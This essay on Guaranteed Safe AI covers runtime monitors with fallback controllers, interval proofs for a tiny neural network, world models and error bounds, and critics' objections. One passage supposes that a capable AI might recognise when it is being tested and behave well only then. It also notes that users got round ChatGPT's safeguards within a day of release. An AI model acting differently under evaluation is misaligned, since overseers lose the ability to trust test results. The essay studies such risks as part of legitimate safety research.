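An alarm is useful only if the vehicle has something safe to do next. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a monitor that detects when a vehicle no longer slows down as quickly as it should. The vehicle could brake earlier, avoid the more hazardous conditions, or stop altogether. Detecting the fault doesn't determine which response is right, so the developers have to choose one and verify it.

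The fallback also needs its own proof, which must not depend on the assumption that has just failed. Stopping isn't always safe, even when it seems the obvious choice. A car might stop on a railway crossing, and a drone can't stop without somewhere to land. For the ordnance vehicle, stopping with a shell aboard may be safe in an empty field but dangerous next to the people who set off the alarm.

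The fallback has to start early enough too. Let t be the time from the violation until the brakes respond, and suppose the vehicle keeps its speed v until then. It can stop in time only if the distance to the obstacle satisfies

d ≥ v·t + v²/(2b).

At 10 m/s, with b = 5 m/s² and a delay of half a second, the vehicle needs 15 m to stop. If a crate falls off a lorry 12 m ahead, the vehicle will hit it at about 5.5 m/s even if the monitor works perfectly. Some assumptions are even harder to check in time. On the wet road, the vehicle can detect that its brakes are weak only by braking hard, when it may already be too close to stop.

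In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann describes a design in which an advanced controller drives and a simpler, more conservative one stands by. Before every move, the verifier has to show, a couple of steps ahead, that the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety. If it can't show this, the simple controller takes over. The verifier doesn't have to show that the advanced controller will be safe indefinitely, so that controller can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can predict the next few moments correctly. That prediction still needs a model of the vehicle and its surroundings.

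### A proof about two pixels

Verifiers can prove some things about neural networks directly. Take a tiny network that looks at two pixels with brightness x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1. It computes

h = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and s = 2h − 0.5,

and reports a pedestrian if s is above zero. For the image (0.8, 0.3), h is 0.5 and s is 0.5, so it reports one.

If each pixel can change by up to 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4, so h lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and s between 0.1 and 0.9. The score s is positive throughout this range, which proves that no such change can alter the answer. If each pixel can change by up to 0.2, the lower limit for s falls to −0.3. The image (0.6, 0.5) has exactly that score, so it is a counterexample.

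A verifier can push ranges through a large network layer by layer in the same way. The ranges tend to become too wide, because the calculation ignores that different neurons depend on the same pixels. The verifier may then fail to prove a property that is true. It can split the pixel ranges into smaller pieces and try again, but the number of pieces grows quickly.

A bigger problem is that each proof covers very little. Two photographs of the same person taken a second apart usually differ by far more than the small change per pixel that the proof allows. A developer who repeats the proof for 10,000 test images has covered only small neighbourhoods of those images, and the next image from the camera will almost certainly lie outside all of them. The proof also treats the label a person gave each test image as the right answer.

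Networks whose inputs are physical quantities are much easier to specify. If a network receives the distance to an obstacle and the vehicle's speed as numbers, an engineer can require it to brake whenever those numbers meet the braking rule's conditions, and a verifier can check this for whole ranges of distance and speed. The requirement can't be written this way for a network that receives a camera image, because the distance isn't one of its inputs.

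Leahy and colleagues use the rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away" to show why it is hard to combine verified parts into a verified whole. The rule involves how the system perceives a pedestrian, what it decides and how it carries out the decision. Each of these may be verifiable in its own terms, but a claim about the whole vehicle has to connect pixels to the system's beliefs and to distances in metres. In November 2024, they called verifying decisions made with opaque AI an unsolved problem.

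The position was similar in June 2025, when *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) discussed turning parts of what a network has learned into verified code. Its example is a physicist who could program a method for steering a rocket, but not the method by which she recognises her own mother. Detecting pedestrians is a recognition task too, so even if researchers succeed in extracting verified code from networks, that code may cover steering but not perception.

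### A world model for advanced AI

Some researchers want this kind of guarantee for AI systems far more general than a vehicle. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of methods with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Russell and Tegmark, who drafted the 2015 research priorities, are co-authors.

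In four-variable terms, the world model has to supply NAT, IN and OUT, and the specification supplies REQ. Somebody has to write both before verification can start. Heitmeyer and Leonard faced the same difficulty with one Navy vehicle, but the model may now have to include people, economies or living cells.

The first reason to try is that testing is weak evidence of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues write that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might recognise when it was being tested and behave well only then. No number of passed tests would rule this out, but a proof about what the system can do wouldn't depend on how it behaves in tests.

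Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned source of causal models, tested against models that people have made |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
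| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |

Level 5 has simple examples, although it sounds the most ambitious. If the software is correct, "The robot never heads home while its sensor reads loaded" is true in any world. To prove anything about outcomes, such as whether a shell ends up in the base, a developer needs one of the other levels.

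For a system with limited surroundings, such as an aircraft controller, engineers can write the world model by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this may be impossible when an AI deals with human users or the world economy. They suggest that language models could write the model as a program, or that other learning methods could infer it from data, with people checking the result. As with models of existing software, the hard part is making sure the model is accurate. This is harder for the world economy than for a database, which engineers can run again when the model and the recorded runs disagree.

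### How wrong may the world model be?

The proposal allows for an imperfect model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a calculation for a model that is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. If the AI provably meets its specification for n steps according to the model, it will do so in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose a vehicle makes two decisions a second for eight hours, which is 57,600 steps. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for the day is about 94%. To raise it to 99.99%, ε has to be below about 1.7 in a billion. The formula takes ε as given. If developers estimate it by watching the model make predictions, the 3/n rule applies, and they need about 1.7 billion independent steps without an error. One vehicle would have to drive day and night for 27 years to collect them, which is the same problem that test fleets face.

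One way round this is to use a *sound overapproximation*, a model that allows everything the real world can do, and possibly more. The braking rule models a pedestrian this way when it assumes only a maximum speed. If people move at no more than 3 m/s, then after two seconds a person will be within 6 m of their present position, whatever they intend to do, and a vehicle that can stop in two seconds can use that limit. After 20 seconds the person could be anywhere within 60 m, and a vehicle that had to plan that far ahead might never be allowed to move.

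Dalrymple and colleagues want to treat human behaviour in general this way, because they doubt that any model of it could be both accurate and understandable. This works well for the road, but what it would mean for a chatbot is much less clear. If the model allows people to do anything with an answer, hardly any answer is provably harmless, and somebody has to justify any tighter limit. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how to produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, and I don't know of a good answer.

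### The critics

Andrew Dickson, whose objections Ammann quotes and answers, argues that any guarantees will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He points to the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers used formal tools to check its onboard software before launch. They had no proof about the landing itself, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Dickson considers it much more reasonable to use formal models to roughly estimate failure rates, but he thinks the advocates are promising failure rates of zero.

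Martinez Suñe replies that this misdescribes the proposal, which doesn't depend on a zero failure rate and allows probabilities in the specification itself. The paper's definition supports him on this point, since it accepts a bound on the probability of harm, or even an estimate that approaches the right bound as computing power increases. But a proved bound of 1% still needs a sound world model, so the reply corrects Dickson's account of the goal but doesn't answer his main objection.

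Dickson also argues that a proof would need detailed data about the starting state of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree, because even with perfect physics, a verifier couldn't tell whether a molecule is poisonous without facts about human cells. Ammann answers that a model needs complete data only if its predictions have to be exact, and that it can be enough to know that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees.

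That is right for temperatures. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, doubts that anything similar is possible for biology, where he says the proposals require something like a thousand years of progress. Researchers don't know what much of human RNA does, so they can't set a safe upper limit on how much a new molecule might affect it. A very cautious limit might forbid every new medicine.

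Ammann's example of a useful simplification comes from a table tennis robot from Google DeepMind. Its developers trained it in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and it can beat most human players. This shows that a crude model can be good enough to act on, but not that it can support a guarantee, and Ammann notes that this one had no certified limit on its error. She suggests that a monitor could switch to a backup controller when the data depart from the model.

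A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* likes the monitoring but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. I think this objection doesn't apply to a conditional guarantee, since the monitor checks whether the condition holds. But it is a good reason to be suspicious of anyone who states the guarantee without the condition. Monitoring also helps least where the stakes are highest. A table tennis robot can switch controllers after losing a point, but nobody can recall a virus after its release.

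Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that good world models must be possible. An AI is most dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires it to predict the world. If such an AI can exist, then so can a sufficiently accurate model. This may be true, but the model could be inside a neural network in a form that people can't audit and verifiers can't use. An AI could also do great harm with a plan that works one time in ten.

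They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs requires writing them down. That is an advantage, as it was for the braking rule. But it doesn't make the assumptions more likely to be true, and a developer who can't write them down gets no guarantee.

The debate had changed little by mid-2025. *The Singapore Consensus* lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area, but says that sound simplifications of physical laws "remain challenging to construct". The two sides are closest on software. Ammann expects early benefits from securing critical infrastructure, and Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write formally verified programs, though not as a substitute for other safety work. Programming languages already have exact rules, which provide much of the model before a project starts, but nobody has comparable rules for a cell or a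 conversation.
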